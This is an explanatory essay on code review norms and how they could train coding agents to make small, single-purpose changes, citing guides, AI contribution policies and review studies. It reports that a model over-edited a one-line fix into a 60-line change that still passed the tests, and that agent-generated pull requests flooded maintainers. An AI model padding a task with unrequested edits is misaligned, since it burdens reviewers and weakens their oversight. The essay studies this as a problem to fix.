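# Teaching coding agents to make small, reviewable changes: what code review practice can supply

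## How code review works and what makes a change reviewable

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change enters the project's shared code. Many companies and open-source projects, perhaps most, do it in some form. The code review chapter of Google's book on software engineering describes a strict version in which nearly every change goes to a reviewer, however small. Google's reviewers look for bugs, but the company puts more weight on whether other engineers will understand the code as it ages and grows.

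Much of the code that reviewers now read comes from coding agents, which are language models that can open a project's files, edit them and run commands. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google figure for April 2026, when AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers still reviewed and approved it. Those engineers expect a change to do one thing, touch little else and be easy to check, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

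### From task to merge

Suppose a billing program contains this Python function, which adds up the first few invoices in a list:

```python
def total_due(amounts, count):
    t = 0
    for i in range(count - 1):
        t += amounts[i]
    return t
```

The loop stops one invoice early, which programmers call an off-by-one error. Given invoices of 10, 20 and 30 and a count of 3, the function returns 30 instead of 60. A customer complains, and somebody's write-up of the complaint becomes the task.

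The author, who may be a person or an agent, corrects one line in a private copy of the code. Most projects keep their history with a program called Git, which stores the edit as a commit (a saved set of edits with a short message) and can display it as a diff, the list of lines a change adds, removes or alters:

```diff
-    for i in range(count - 1):
+    for i in range(count):
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. The author also writes a test, a short piece of code that runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Here the test checks that 10, 20 and 30 add up to 60. Google wants a bug fix to contain only the fix and, usually, a test that would have caught the bug.

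Next the author opens a pull request, a proposal to add the commit to the shared code, with a description of what the change does and why. (Older projects call this a patch, and Google calls it a changelist, or CL.) Automated checks usually come first. At Google, before any reviewer gets a message, these checks run the tests, check the formatting and scan the code for common mistakes, and they can block the change. Then a reviewer reads the diff and comments on particular lines. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three possible verdicts: comment, approve, or request changes. If the reviewer requests changes, the author uploads a new version, and they repeat this until the reviewer is satisfied or gives up on the change.

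On open-source projects, a maintainer usually makes the final decision on whether to merge a change, or accept it into the main code. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) calls these people integrators. Google requires three approvals. Another engineer must find the code correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the code must agree that the change belongs there, and someone with a qualification in the programming language must confirm that it follows good style. One person often gives all three approvals.

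After a review, the project still has the change's description, each version of the diff, the reviewers' comments and the outcome. These records are most of the data needed to train an agent on reviewers' judgement.

### The same fix with three extras

Now suppose the author fixes the same bug but, while in the file, also gives `t` a clearer name, spreads the function's first line over four lines and adds a check on the input:

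```diff
-def total_due(amounts, count):
-    t = 0
-    for i in range(count - 1):
-        t += amounts[i]
-    return t
+def total_due(
+    amounts,
+    count,
+):
+    if count < 1:
+        raise ValueError("count must be at least 1")
+    total = 0
+    for i in range(count):
+        total += amounts[i]
+    return total
```

The diff now removes five lines and adds ten, instead of removing one and adding one, and it marks every line of the original function as changed. The repair is in the eighth of the ten new lines.

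For the short version, the reviewer only had to decide whether the loop should run `count` times. For the long version, the reviewer also has to confirm that the new name replaced the old one everywhere and that the two inputs are still in the same order, since other code may pass them by position. Those two checks take seconds. The new input check takes longer to review. Previously, a count of zero gave a total of zero because the loop had nothing to do, but now it stops the program with an error. The diff doesn't show whether any part of the program asks for the total of a customer who has no invoices yet, so the reviewer has to search the project for every use of `total_due`.

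Reviewers can also miss mistakes in a large change because their attention is limited. Harold, in *In Praise of Small Pull Requests*, a one-page sheet for Google's programmers, asks whether a reader would notice one condition with its logic reversed in a pull request that touches 40 files and does several things. The reader probably would if the diff contained only that condition and its test.

Both versions pass the test. A test compares outputs for inputs chosen in advance. Line breaks and local variable names don't affect the output here, so no ordinary test of the function's results can detect changes to them. The input check affects the output only for counts below one, which no test uses. Passing is therefore equally strong evidence for both versions. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) shows a real and much larger case, in which changing one line fixes a function's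 off-by-one bug. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and handling for missing values, and its repair passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

The extra changes cause the most trouble when something goes wrong later. Suppose the team merges the long version as one commit, and the check then makes the billing page crash for every new customer. The quickest remedy is `git revert`, which, according to Git's manual, reverses the changes that an existing commit introduced. This stops the crash but also brings back the wrong totals. If the check had been in its own commit, the team could have reverted that commit and kept the fix. An engineer can still remove the check by hand, but that is a new edit, made in a hurry, that needs its own review.

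The long version also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. A related command, `git bisect`, searches the history for the commit where a failure first appears. If that commit contains four edits instead of one, someone still has to work out which edit caused the failure. And because the long version changes every line of the function, it is more likely to conflict with a colleague's work on the same function.

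The rename, the new layout and the input check are drive-by changes, edits made in passing that are unrelated to the pull request's stated purpose. They make the pull request a tangled change, one that mixes several purposes. People made tangled changes long before agents did. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) cites earlier work that found 297 tangled commits among 1,296 bug fixes from eight projects. Researchers have found unrelated improvements, documentation, formatting and refactoring in such commits.

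Refactoring has a narrower meaning than "tidying up". Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, reserves the term for changes to a program's internal structure that make it easier to understand and modify without changing its observable behaviour. The rename is a refactoring, but the input check isn't, because it alters what the function does. A reviewer reads a refactoring to confirm that behaviour stayed the same, and a bug fix to confirm that it changed in the right way. Beck, in *Structure & Behavior PRs*, says programmers should never combine the two in one pull request, and should label each pull request so that the reviewer knows which to expect.

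Zhu and colleagues define over-editing as a correct repair that changes more code than the smallest fix requires. It overlaps with drive-by change but is distinct from it. For example, an author could replace the whole body of `total_due` with `return sum(amounts[:count])` solely to fix the bug, and many programmers would prefer the result. But when `count` is larger than the number of invoices, the original loop stops with an error, while the new line adds up the available amounts without one. The reviewer then has to assess a change to a part of the function that nobody had complained about. Scope discipline, the habit of changing only what the task needs, prevents both over-editing and drive-by changes.

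The norm allows some extra lines. Google's *Small CLs*, the company's public guide for authors, permits a small cleanup, such as a better name for a local variable, in the same change as a bug fix, and leaves it to the people involved to decide when a cleanup is too big to include. Reviewers sometimes widen the task themselves, and Google considers it reasonable for them to ask a teammate to address a related concern in the same change, provided the change stays small. By that standard, the rename of `t` is probably fine and the input check is not, although the rename touches more lines.

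### Small, single-purpose and easy to review

Programmers often use these three descriptions as if they meant the same thing. They come apart quite easily.

Without the rename and the new layout, the long version of the fix would contain only one corrected line and a two-line input check. That change is small, but it still has two purposes, and `git revert` would still undo both edits.

A change with a single purpose can also be very large. Harold gives the example of changing the type of an input to a widely used function, which may mean editing many dozens of files at once because all the code that calls the function has to change too. Splitting such a change into smaller pieces can leave the program broken after some of the pieces are applied. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a program that looks up its storage system by name in a list. One edit replaces the entry `local` in the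 list with `sqlite`, and another changes the default name from `local` to `sqlite`. The two edits belong in one commit because, if only one is applied, the default name is not in the list and the program fails to load.

Large changes are not always hard to review. When a tool has made the same mechanical edit across the whole codebase, Google asks reviewers to raise only concerns specific to their own code, because the process behind the edits has already been reviewed.

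People can also badly misjudge a tiny change with a single purpose, as *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) shows in its account of one of the better-known accidents in open-source software. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a Linux operating system, wanted to silence a debugging tool's warnings about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The warnings led to two nearly identical lines of code. The maintainer did not fully understand the code, said so, and asked on the OpenSSL mailing list whether it was all right to remove them. Two people replied, and both in effect said yes. One line was dispensable, but the other fed unpredictable data into the generator that produces random numbers for encryption keys. Without it, a standard key-making program on Debian could produce only 32,767 different keys of any given type and size, and nobody noticed for almost two years. When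 a reader suggested that tests could have helped, Cox could not think of a plausible one that would have caught the fault, because the numbers from any single run still looked perfectly random.

Although the edit was small, the reviewers lacked context because the message to the mailing list left out which functions the two lines belonged to. Cox thinks an OpenSSL developer would likely have caught the mistake in a proper side-by-side diff.

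*What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review* (Ram, Sawant and colleagues, 2018) is the fullest attempt to define ease of review. It draws on 43 academic and practitioner sources, interviews with ten professional developers, and 35 developers' ratings of 98 real changes they had just reviewed. It defines a reviewable change as one that is well explained, properly sized and self-contained, and in keeping with the project's style. Size and description were among the strongest factors. One change was praised for being small but got one star out of five because it had no description.

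Ram and colleagues also found only a weak connection between how easy a change is to review and whether the project accepts it. Their opening example is a pull request to Mockito, a Java testing tool, that tackled three separate issues in disorganized, half-finished commits. The reviewers objected and demanded several rounds of rework before merging it, so treating merged pull requests as well scoped would misclassify this one.

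### Three ways to train an agent

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired output. Here, each example consists of a task, the existing code, and the diff a good author would have produced, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar diffs. The method needs only examples of good changes. Zhu and colleagues created theirs by breaking working programs in known places and using the changes that undid the damage as the desired output.

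Preference training uses pairs of outputs for the same task, with the better one marked. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. The two versions of the `total_due` fix would make a good pair, since both work and only one stays within the task. Such pairs are hard to find in real projects, which rarely receive two finished fixes for one bug, though a pull request that a reviewer sent back does provide versions from before and after the review. Zhu and colleagues instead had a model write eight repairs for each broken program, discarded those that failed the tests, and paired the smallest remaining edit with the largest.

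In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, a formula called the reward scores each attempt, and training shifts the model toward the attempts that scored well. This doesn't require example answers, but it does require tasks on which a computer can run and score the attempts, and a reward that captures what people want. A reward based only on passing tests gives both versions of the `total_due` fix full marks, so it doesn't train the agent to leave out the extras.

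All three methods need somebody to turn the norm into data or a formula, and the norm is spread across several sources. Some of it is in documents, such as Google's guide and the contribution rules that open-source projects publish. Some is in the record of what projects merged, rejected and sent back. Ram and colleagues interviewed ten developers, three of whom advised newcomers to open source to learn from the patches that were accepted. The rest is in reviewers' heads, and they don't always write it down. Reviewers in the same study told the researchers good and sometimes bad things about a change that they never wrote in the review. An agent can read the documents and train on the records, but it has access to a reviewer's unwritten judgement only where that judgement left a trace.

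## What contribution guides require and what they leave to judgement

The Linux kernel's contribution guide, *Submitting patches*, contains one of the plainest statements of the norm that each patch should make one logical change. An author who fixes bugs in a driver and also makes the driver faster should send at least two patches. An author who makes a single change across many files should send one, because kernel developers divide patches by purpose, largely regardless of how many files each patch touches.

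A reviewer must be able to understand and verify each patch, and each patch must be worth merging on its own merits. Larger work goes out as a series of patches, and the Linux kernel must build and run after every one, because `git bisect` may stop at any point in the series. A companion guide, *Posting patches*, warns that if one patch fixes a critical security bug, rearranges a few structures and reformats the code, reviewers may well pass over it and the project will lose the fix.

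A single patch can still be big, such as a whole new driver, if one line is enough to describe it. Developers can also split changes too far. One posted the edits to a single file as 500 separate patches, which was unpopular on the mailing list. The kernel developers admit that splitting is a bit of an art and that some contributors take a long time to learn it.

Google asks for one self-contained change. About 100 lines is usually reasonable, and 1,000 is usually too many. The number of files also matters, so 200 lines in one file might be fine, but 200 lines across 50 files would usually be too large. A kernel developer might accept that second change if it was all one change. Google wants small changes because the reviewer often has none of the context that the author has built up. Google's reviewers can reject a change purely for its size, and an author who can't split a large change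 should get the reviewers' consent before sending it. But Google also tells authors that a small change is a focused one and that line count is not the only measure, so the numbers are only rough guidance.

Git's own developers have a narrower rule, which covers only style. They welcome style fixes that prepare for a real change to the same code. Otherwise they want contributors to avoid churn, meaning edits that alter many lines for little gain, because tidying code already in the project isn't worth the noise it adds to the history.

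Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, recommends splitting pull requests of 500 lines or more. Its reviewers struggle to find enough uninterrupted time for a large one, the discussion gets lost among several threads, and authors can act on feedback more easily before they have polished an approach too much. An author who worries that splitting will obscure the overall design can open a large draft pull request to show how the pieces fit together.

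These projects may be unusually explicit. Elazhary, Storey and colleagues (2019), in *Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, analysed the guidelines of 72 very active GitHub projects and found rules on code style in 72% of them and requests for test cases in 53%. The size of a contribution came up as a criterion for accepting it, but they don't list it among the common themes. They complain that guidelines devote space to details a tool could check, when they could record what the core team knows but hasn't written down.

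In *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short*, Zheng, Zhou and Tan (2026) derived 30 types of guidance from the contribution guides of 500 popular projects. One type is the organization of commits. Another is the scope of contributions, meaning which contributions a project will accept. None of the 30 labels refers to the size of a change.

Projects also depart from their written guidelines. Elazhary and colleagues compared the guidelines of 53 projects with four weeks of recorded activity and found that about 68% diverged significantly from the process they described. Much of the divergence came from commits that went straight into the main branch without a linked pull request, which happened in 52 of the 53 projects. The comparison covered how changes get into the code but not whether each change did only one thing, so the 68% doesn't measure how often projects break their own rules on scope.

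### Leaving code cleaner than you found it

Robert C. Martin, a widely read writer on programming, gives nearly the opposite advice in *The Boy Scout Rule*. He applies the scouts' rule about campgrounds to code, asking programmers to leave every module, or unit of code, a little cleaner than they found it, whoever made the mess. Martin argues that if everyone did this, software would gradually improve with use instead of deteriorating.

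Fowler's *Opportunistic Refactoring* (2011) makes the fuller case for fixing small problems in passing. If nobody tidies the code, it degrades, the team slows down, and eventually the team has to ask its sponsors for time just to clean up. Small repairs avoid this, and they accumulate in the parts of the code people visit most, where clean code is most valuable. Fowler says that a programmer who spots a problem in a quite different area should usually fix that now too, because "another day often doesn't come."

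Fowler requires the tests to pass before refactoring starts and to be good enough to catch a mistake. He also requires the programmer to know when to stop, since one repair tends to reveal another.

Fowler and the kernel developers disagree less than they appear to, because both accept that cleanup complicates a merge. Fowler is wary of feature branches, which are separate lines of work that a team merges when they are finished, because cleaning up code on a branch makes merging harder and so discourages people from cleaning up. Pull requests usually come from such branches. Fowler would change the branching, while the kernel developers would move the cleanup. It probably also matters who bears the burden of the cleanup. A team member who tidies a function will often be the person maintaining it next month, but when a stranger tidies it, somebody else has to check the work and may never hear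 from the stranger again.

The usual compromise is to do the cleanup separately. Fowler describes preparatory refactoring, in which a programmer first reshapes the existing code so that the new work is easy to add. Google likewise suggests that an author facing a large change send the refactoring first, by itself. Public Object's *Code Changes Should Be Small or Mechanical* (2023) also raises concerns about refactorings that swell a pull request, and includes an admission of mistakes made in them.

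Putting the cleanup in a separate commit works for the kernel, where each patch in a series stays separate. It works less well at DataFusion, whose maintainers squash every pull request into one commit when they merge it. The separate commits help the reviewer, but `git revert` would later remove the fix and the cleanup together, so an author there needs two pull requests.

Many projects also tolerate small cleanups close to the work. Porsche's *The Boy Scout Rule*, a page of guidance for the carmaker's developers, repeats Martin's advice but limits it to the area they are working on. Code with Jason's *Why the Boy Scout Rule is insufficient* says that small improvements along the way are often fine, but objects to them when they make a pull request hard to read.

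### Where two careful readers would disagree

Under these rules, most of the long version of the `total_due` fix is easy to judge. The input check isn't a refactoring, so Fowler's argument doesn't cover it, and a kernel developer would consider it a second logical change. Spreading the original first line over four lines is churn, because the line was short and broke no obvious style rule.

The rename of `t` is harder. With only the fix beside it, the diff looks like this:

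```diff
-    t = 0
-    for i in range(count - 1):
-        t += amounts[i]
-    return t
+    total = 0
+    for i in range(count):
+        total += amounts[i]
+    return total
```

Two careful readers could understand the guidance correctly and still disagree about whether to merge this change. One would merge it because the renamed variable exists only inside the function being fixed, and `t` is the sort of name that Martin wants people to improve. The other would apply the kernel's rule against mixing types of change and ask for the rename as a second patch, partly because the maintainer of an older release may want to copy over only the one-line fix.

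Suppose the same file contains another function, `total_paid`, with the same `count - 1` in its loop. The author could fix one function and write "Fix off-by-one error in total_due", or fix both and write "Fix off-by-one errors in invoice totals". Each description fits on one line and names a single logical change. One reader might be annoyed if the author fixed only one of two identical mistakes. Another might object that nobody has complained about `total_paid`, and that other code may already add the missing invoice back in. The kernel's rule doesn't determine which is right, because the author chooses how broadly to describe the change.

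The guides also disagree on how close a cleanup must be to the main change. Porsche limits it to the current area and Martin to the module, while Fowler sets no fixed boundary. Google's example is a local variable, which leaves open what to do about a neighbouring function. The strictest limit comes from *Creating a Proper Path for Clean-up Patches* (midg3t, 2008), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN. The commenter wants whitespace corrected only on a line or block that is already changing, because whitespace-only commits clutter the record of who changed each line and why. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the kernel's warning against mixing reformatting with a fix.

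The guides also differ on size. A focused change of 400 lines is four times the size Google considers comfortable, but still below the point where DataFusion suggests splitting. The kernel developers' rule gives no figure.

### Rules written because of agents

Maintainers used to be able to leave many of these expectations unwritten, because a polished pull request was reasonable evidence that its author had worked on it and understood it. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, argues that this evidence is now worthless. Nelson wrote the policy for the Rust programming language's main code repository, where reviewers had been inconsistently enforcing unpublished rules against contributions written with language models. New contributors could not find out what the rules were. In practice, Nelson writes, any contribution was allowed as long as it was "not obviously horrible."

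Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 AI policies, most of them from GitHub's 2,000 most popular repositories, and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code. They classified each policy on six points, including disclosure, accountability and human involvement, but none covers the size or scope of a change. The policies contained 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions. Of these, 91 were threats to close pull requests, often with little or no review, and only three limited how many pull requests a contributor could open.

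One policy in the collection does use a line count. The game engine Godot presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise. The threshold helps to define "substantial" code in a policy on AI use, partly for copyright reasons, and does not measure whether a change needed all of its lines.

Apache DataFusion's experience shows how quickly written guidance can fall behind. By February 2026 the project already had its 500-line advice. It also required authors to understand the core ideas of an AI-assisted change from end to end and to point out the parts they were unsure of. The maintainers explained that review exists to finish the task and spread knowledge of the code, and that an "AI dump" does neither. Board minutes of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project, record that the guidelines seemed to be working well.

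By autumn 2026, DataFusion's contribution guidelines were not enough to manage the volume of pull requests. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb, who helps maintain the project, used to feel that anyone who had taken the trouble to write a pull request deserved a review, but found that this no longer made sense once a short prompt could produce one.

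The maintainers responded by limiting contributors without write access (permission to change the shared code directly) to three open pull requests, not counting drafts. They told agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. They also closed more of the contributions whose authors ignored review comments or pasted in an agent's replies, and moved the automated tests onto contributors' own computing allowance. These measures address the volume of contributions, their authorship and who supplies the computing for tests, but none restricts what a diff may contain.

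Individual reviewers at DataFusion still have to deal with the scope of pull requests. Lamb began requesting changes much more freely, and describes one pull request that shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 over several revisions before it was merged. Another went from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb asked the author to read the comments in the code and rewrite them in their own words. Lamb picked these examples, so they can't show how much excess code agents usually submit, but they do show how much a reviewer can sometimes get cut.

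Lamb's third example suggests that smaller changes are not always better. Several contributors sent one-off patches to the code that plans subqueries (queries inside other queries). Each patch added a special case for some new query and led to bugs that gave wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and started on a general design, which is a much bigger change.

In June 2026, GitHub made the cap on open pull requests a feature that any repository can use (GitHub, 2026). *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. Maintainers set how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once. Pull requests opened by that person's AI agent count towards the limit, but drafts don't, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub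 argues that contributors will choose more carefully what to submit if they can have only a few pull requests open.

A cap of this kind limits the number of pull requests but not their size, and it may even encourage larger ones. A DataFusion contributor who follows the advice to split a big change into five focused pull requests can have only three of them under review at once, whereas the same work in one unwieldy pull request takes up a single place. The contributor can keep the other two as drafts to stay within the cap, but must then wait to have them reviewed.

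Some recent rules do address scope. Icechunk's *AI Usage Policy* comes closest to a written rule for keeping changes small. Icechunk's maintainers ask contributors to minimize changes and avoid "unnecessary or loosely related" ones, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Autoware, an open-source project for self-driving vehicles, tells contributors in its *AI contribution policy* to scope the work before generating it, instead of submitting whatever a single run of the agent produced. The Rust compiler team's draft *Proposal* on burdensome pull requests lists code unrelated to the stated purpose among the warning signs that would justify closing a pull request. The table sorts these rules, along with those in the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* and a policy statement from Godot (2026), by what they restrict.

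| Source | Scope | Volume | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache DataFusion | Advice to split pull requests of 500 lines or more | Three open pull requests | Meaningful human supervision |
| GitHub | None | A cap that maintainers choose | None |
| Icechunk | No unnecessary or loosely related changes | None | Author must review every line |
| Autoware | Small enough for a human to follow | Only as many as the author can see through to a merge | Human review before an agent posts anything |
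| Rust compiler team | Code must match the stated purpose (draft) | None | None |
| Rust Project | None | A pause if over half of merges in six weeks are AI-created | A reviewer's agreement in advance, and disclosure |
| Godot | Newcomers need permission for features and major refactoring | None | No substantial AI-written code |

The scope rules still depend on someone's judgement of what counts as unnecessary, loosely related or small enough. Projects also set different rules about who gets latitude. Godot treats anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests as a newcomer. The Rust Project scrutinises new contributors more closely and exempts its own members from the rule that AI-created changes must be non-critical, although it strongly discourages them from using the exemption. Autoware's maintainers hold themselves to the same rules as everyone else.

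Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, puts users of the software and previous contributors near the front of the queue, and also favours GitHub accounts that are more than a year old and have a reasonable history. Lamb concedes that this makes it hard for newcomers to build a record. An agent working through a trusted contributor's account would presumably benefit from that person's reputation, while the same diff from a new account might wait for weeks.

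## How reviewers respond to oversized and mixed changes by people

According to most guides, a reviewer who receives a bug fix that also includes a rename and some reformatting should ask the author to remove the unrelated changes. Yet mixed changes are common in the histories of long-running projects, so many get through.

Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, read 453 changes from four open-source Java projects and found that 78 (17%) dealt with more than one issue. The share ranged from 8% in Ant, a build tool, to 29% in JFreeChart, a charting library. Herzig and Zeller (2013), in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, looked only at bug fixes. Tao and Kim give Herzig and Zeller's result as 6% to 15% of fixes, while *ChangeBeadsThreader* (2020), a paper on a tool for separating tangled changes, gives it as more than 15% across five Java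 projects. The count across eight projects, also of bug fixes, is 23%. Some of the spread probably reflects how finely each team separated purposes.

These counts cover changes already in the shared code, whether or not anyone reviewed them first. Tao and Kim suspect that projects with an established review practice have fewer mixed changes.

Many of the mixed changes are small. One JFreeChart change modified only six lines, but it fixed a bug, removed an unnecessary keyword and adjusted some formatting. Even a small unrelated edit can introduce a bug. An Ant developer described one change as dealing with read-only files, but it also renamed a function parameter and left the old name in the line that used it. No test caught the mistake. The developer soon fixed it, with a note that began "wrong assignment after I renamed the parameter."

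Evidence about reviewers' tolerance for oversized and mixed changes comes from what they say, what they do with the changes they receive, and how well they review them. These kinds of evidence don't always agree.

### What reviewers say

Developers have called mixed changes "chunky changes" and "code bombs". According to Tao and Kim, their main complaint is that when one change contains several bug fixes, it is hard to tell which lines belong to which bug. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2015) cites similar findings by Bacchelli and Bird, who studied code review at Microsoft and reported that tangled changes often lead to poor or slower reviews.

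Reviewers also object to size. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) collect several such opinions in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* Developers at Mozilla felt that size-related factors had the most influence on how long a review took and how it ended. Participants in another study said that large patches took a long time to read and that small ones were easier to revert. One of the ten developers whom Ram and colleagues interviewed put the limit for a reviewable change at 250 lines, which is between Google's guideline and DataFusion's.

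Such statements are good evidence of what reviewers want but weaker evidence of how a change's size affects its review, because developers misjudge size. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite research in which engineers' beliefs about commit size were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

For *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review*, AlOmar, AlRubaye and colleagues (2021) surveyed 24 Xerox developers who work on the software inside the company's printers. One open question asked what bad refactoring practices they typically caught in review. Only three developers mentioned mixing refactoring with other work, one of whom wrote, "Refactoring changes are intermixed with bug fix changes." But the question didn't mention mixing, so others may have objected to it without writing it down.

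The same developers cited bug fixes and new features as reasons for refactoring about as often as they cited untidy code. AlOmar and colleagues conclude that developers at Xerox interleave refactoring with their other tasks. If so, some developers who dislike receiving mixed changes probably also send them.

### What reviewers do with large changes

Weißgerber, Neu and Diehl (2008), in *Small Patches Get In!*, followed patches emailed to two open-source projects, the audio compressor FLAC and the network file system OpenAFS. They counted a patch as accepted if its lines later appeared in the project's code. FLAC accepted 82 of 196 patches and OpenAFS 637 of 1,628, or about 40% in each case.

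Both FLAC and OpenAFS accepted small patches more often than average. Patches to FLAC that changed at most four lines made up about two-thirds of submissions but 78% of acceptances. Those that changed more than 15 lines made up 16% of submissions and under 4% of acceptances, so FLAC accepted about three out of 31. OpenAFS accepted roughly a quarter of the patches that changed 25 lines or more.

The method exaggerates this gap somewhat. A patch counted as accepted only if every line it added or removed also appeared in a single later revision of the file. If a maintainer accepted a 40-line patch but reworded one line, the patch would count as rejected, which is more likely to happen to a long patch than to a two-line one. The researchers also counted each file changed in an email as a separate patch, so their sizes are not the sizes of whole submissions. Still, three out of 31 is so low that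 the method may not account for the whole gap.

Among accepted patches, size made no clear difference to how long acceptance took. Kudrjavets and colleagues tested the same question on a much larger sample of 826,259 merged pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects in ten programming languages. They found a rank correlation of 0.26 between the number of changed lines and the time from opening to merging, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the larger of two pull requests always takes longer. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.37 in every language, and it was similarly weak for 401,790 reviews from eight projects that use other review tools.

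Neither study found that making a change smaller does much to get it merged sooner. The studies don't conflict about acceptance either, because Kudrjavets and colleagues included only merged pull requests, so their data can't show whether large ones are less likely to be merged.

Kudrjavets and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that size and time are unrelated, since 0.26 is weak but not zero. Their data probably also hide part of the relationship, because they leave out large pull requests that reviewers gave up on and record size only at merging. The DataFusion pull request that shrank to 191 lines during Lamb's review would appear in such data as a fairly small change that took a long time.

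Time to merge also doesn't measure effort, because it includes time spent waiting for a reviewer. A two-line fix can wait all weekend for a one-minute review. The finding therefore doesn't show whether large changes take more of a reviewer's working time, which is the concern in most of the guides.

Half of the merged pull requests in the data changed 22 lines or fewer, and about one in nine changed a single line. But a quarter changed more than 101 lines, and a tenth more than 381, so reviewers merge many changes larger than Google recommends. Kudrjavets and colleagues looked at 100 of the unusually large ones and classed 31 as new code, 25 as major refactoring and only seven as bug fixes. Large pull requests are often a different kind of work from small ones, so simple comparisons of the two are hard to interpret.

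Reviewers rarely give size as the reason for a rejection. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a study of patches to Mozilla and the Eclipse programming environment in which only 0.3% of rejections were attributed to the patch being too large. This figure may understate the effect of size, since a reviewer put off by a huge patch can ignore it or reject it for a bug that is easier to name.

### Requests to take refactoring out

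The best record of how reviewers respond to mixed changes is in their comments. Tao and Kim quote comments on two patches, one to Eclipse and one to Xerces, a library for reading XML files. Reviewers rejected both because they wanted unrelated changes removed. A reviewer on another Java library, Gson, said only that two separate commits would have been preferable. Tao and Kim write that mixing often leads to rejection, but two examples are too few to tell how often.

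AlOmar, Mkaouer and Chouchen (2022), in *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes*, give more examples from OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project. They read 384 of the longest-running refactoring reviews and sorted the reviewers' concerns into 28 types, one of which was refactoring combined with other changes. One reviewer wanted a change to a function's return value separated from the surrounding refactoring. Other parts of OpenStack received that value and might treat "false" and "nothing" differently. The reviewer thought a separate change would make this easier to check.

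Another OpenStack reviewer objected that a change labelled as refactoring altered behaviour, and that the label made it sound safer than it was. A third noticed a lot of refactoring in what might have been a bug fix and asked whether there was still a reason to pursue it. Reviewers sometimes limited the scope themselves. One saw something else that needed refactoring but suggested leaving it for the next patch because the current one already had enough in it.

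AlOmar and colleagues chose lengthy reviews and don't count how many raised each concern. The comments therefore show that OpenStack's reviewers ask for mixed changes to be split and give sensible reasons, but not what share of mixed changes reviewers accept without comment. The researchers also interviewed a senior developer from outside OpenStack to check their categories, and that developer too recommended separating refactoring whenever possible. The developer's employer requires bug fixes to contain only minimal refactoring.

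AlOmar and colleagues also compared 5,505 OpenStack reviews of refactoring with 5,505 other reviews. The typical refactoring review lasted more than twice as long and had nine comments instead of six. But the median refactoring changed 114 lines, compared with 11 in the other group, so the longer reviews may well be due to the size of the changes rather than any difficulty reviewers have with refactoring.

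AlOmar and colleagues made a better-matched comparison at Xerox. They paired 161 refactoring reviews with 161 others by the same authors in the same parts of the software, and the refactoring reviews again took longer and drew more discussion. But they didn't match the changes by size. Both comparisons also compared refactoring with other changes, so neither shows whether a fix that includes drive-by refactoring fares worse than the fix alone.

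Qt, a toolkit for building applications, had a separate branch for refactoring. AlOmar (2024), in *Deciphering Refactoring Branch Dynamics in Modern Code Review*, compared 718 reviews from this branch with 718 reviews of refactoring done elsewhere in Qt. The median review in the separate branch closed more than 100 times as fast and had three comments instead of eight. AlOmar attributes the difference to the separate branch letting reviewers concentrate on one kind of change.

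That may be part of the explanation, but the median change in the refactoring branch had 14 changed lines, against 127.5 elsewhere, so size could explain much of the difference here too. Reviewers may also have been more relaxed about a branch that was still some way from the released product.

### The same code as one pull request or two

di Biase and colleagues avoided this problem by running a controlled experiment in which everyone reviewed the same code. They recruited 28 volunteers: 12 professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students. The program was JPacman, a version of the arcade game with about 3,000 lines of Java. Each participant first added three small features to it, so that nobody reviewed completely unfamiliar code.

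The participants then reviewed about 100 lines of changes across seven files. Some gave one of the game's enemies a new way of choosing its moves. The rest were a refactoring that moved logic shared by all the enemies into one place. The researchers had planted three bugs. Fourteen participants received everything as one pull request with a single commit, and the other 14 received the new feature and the refactoring as two pull requests. All the participants worked wherever they liked, with no time limit, while software recorded their screens.

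| Result | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, all reviewers together | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |
| Median time to find a first bug | 5 min 4 s | 4 min 57 s | 0.79 |
| Median further time to find a second | 3 min 42 s | 6 min 15 s | 0.17 |

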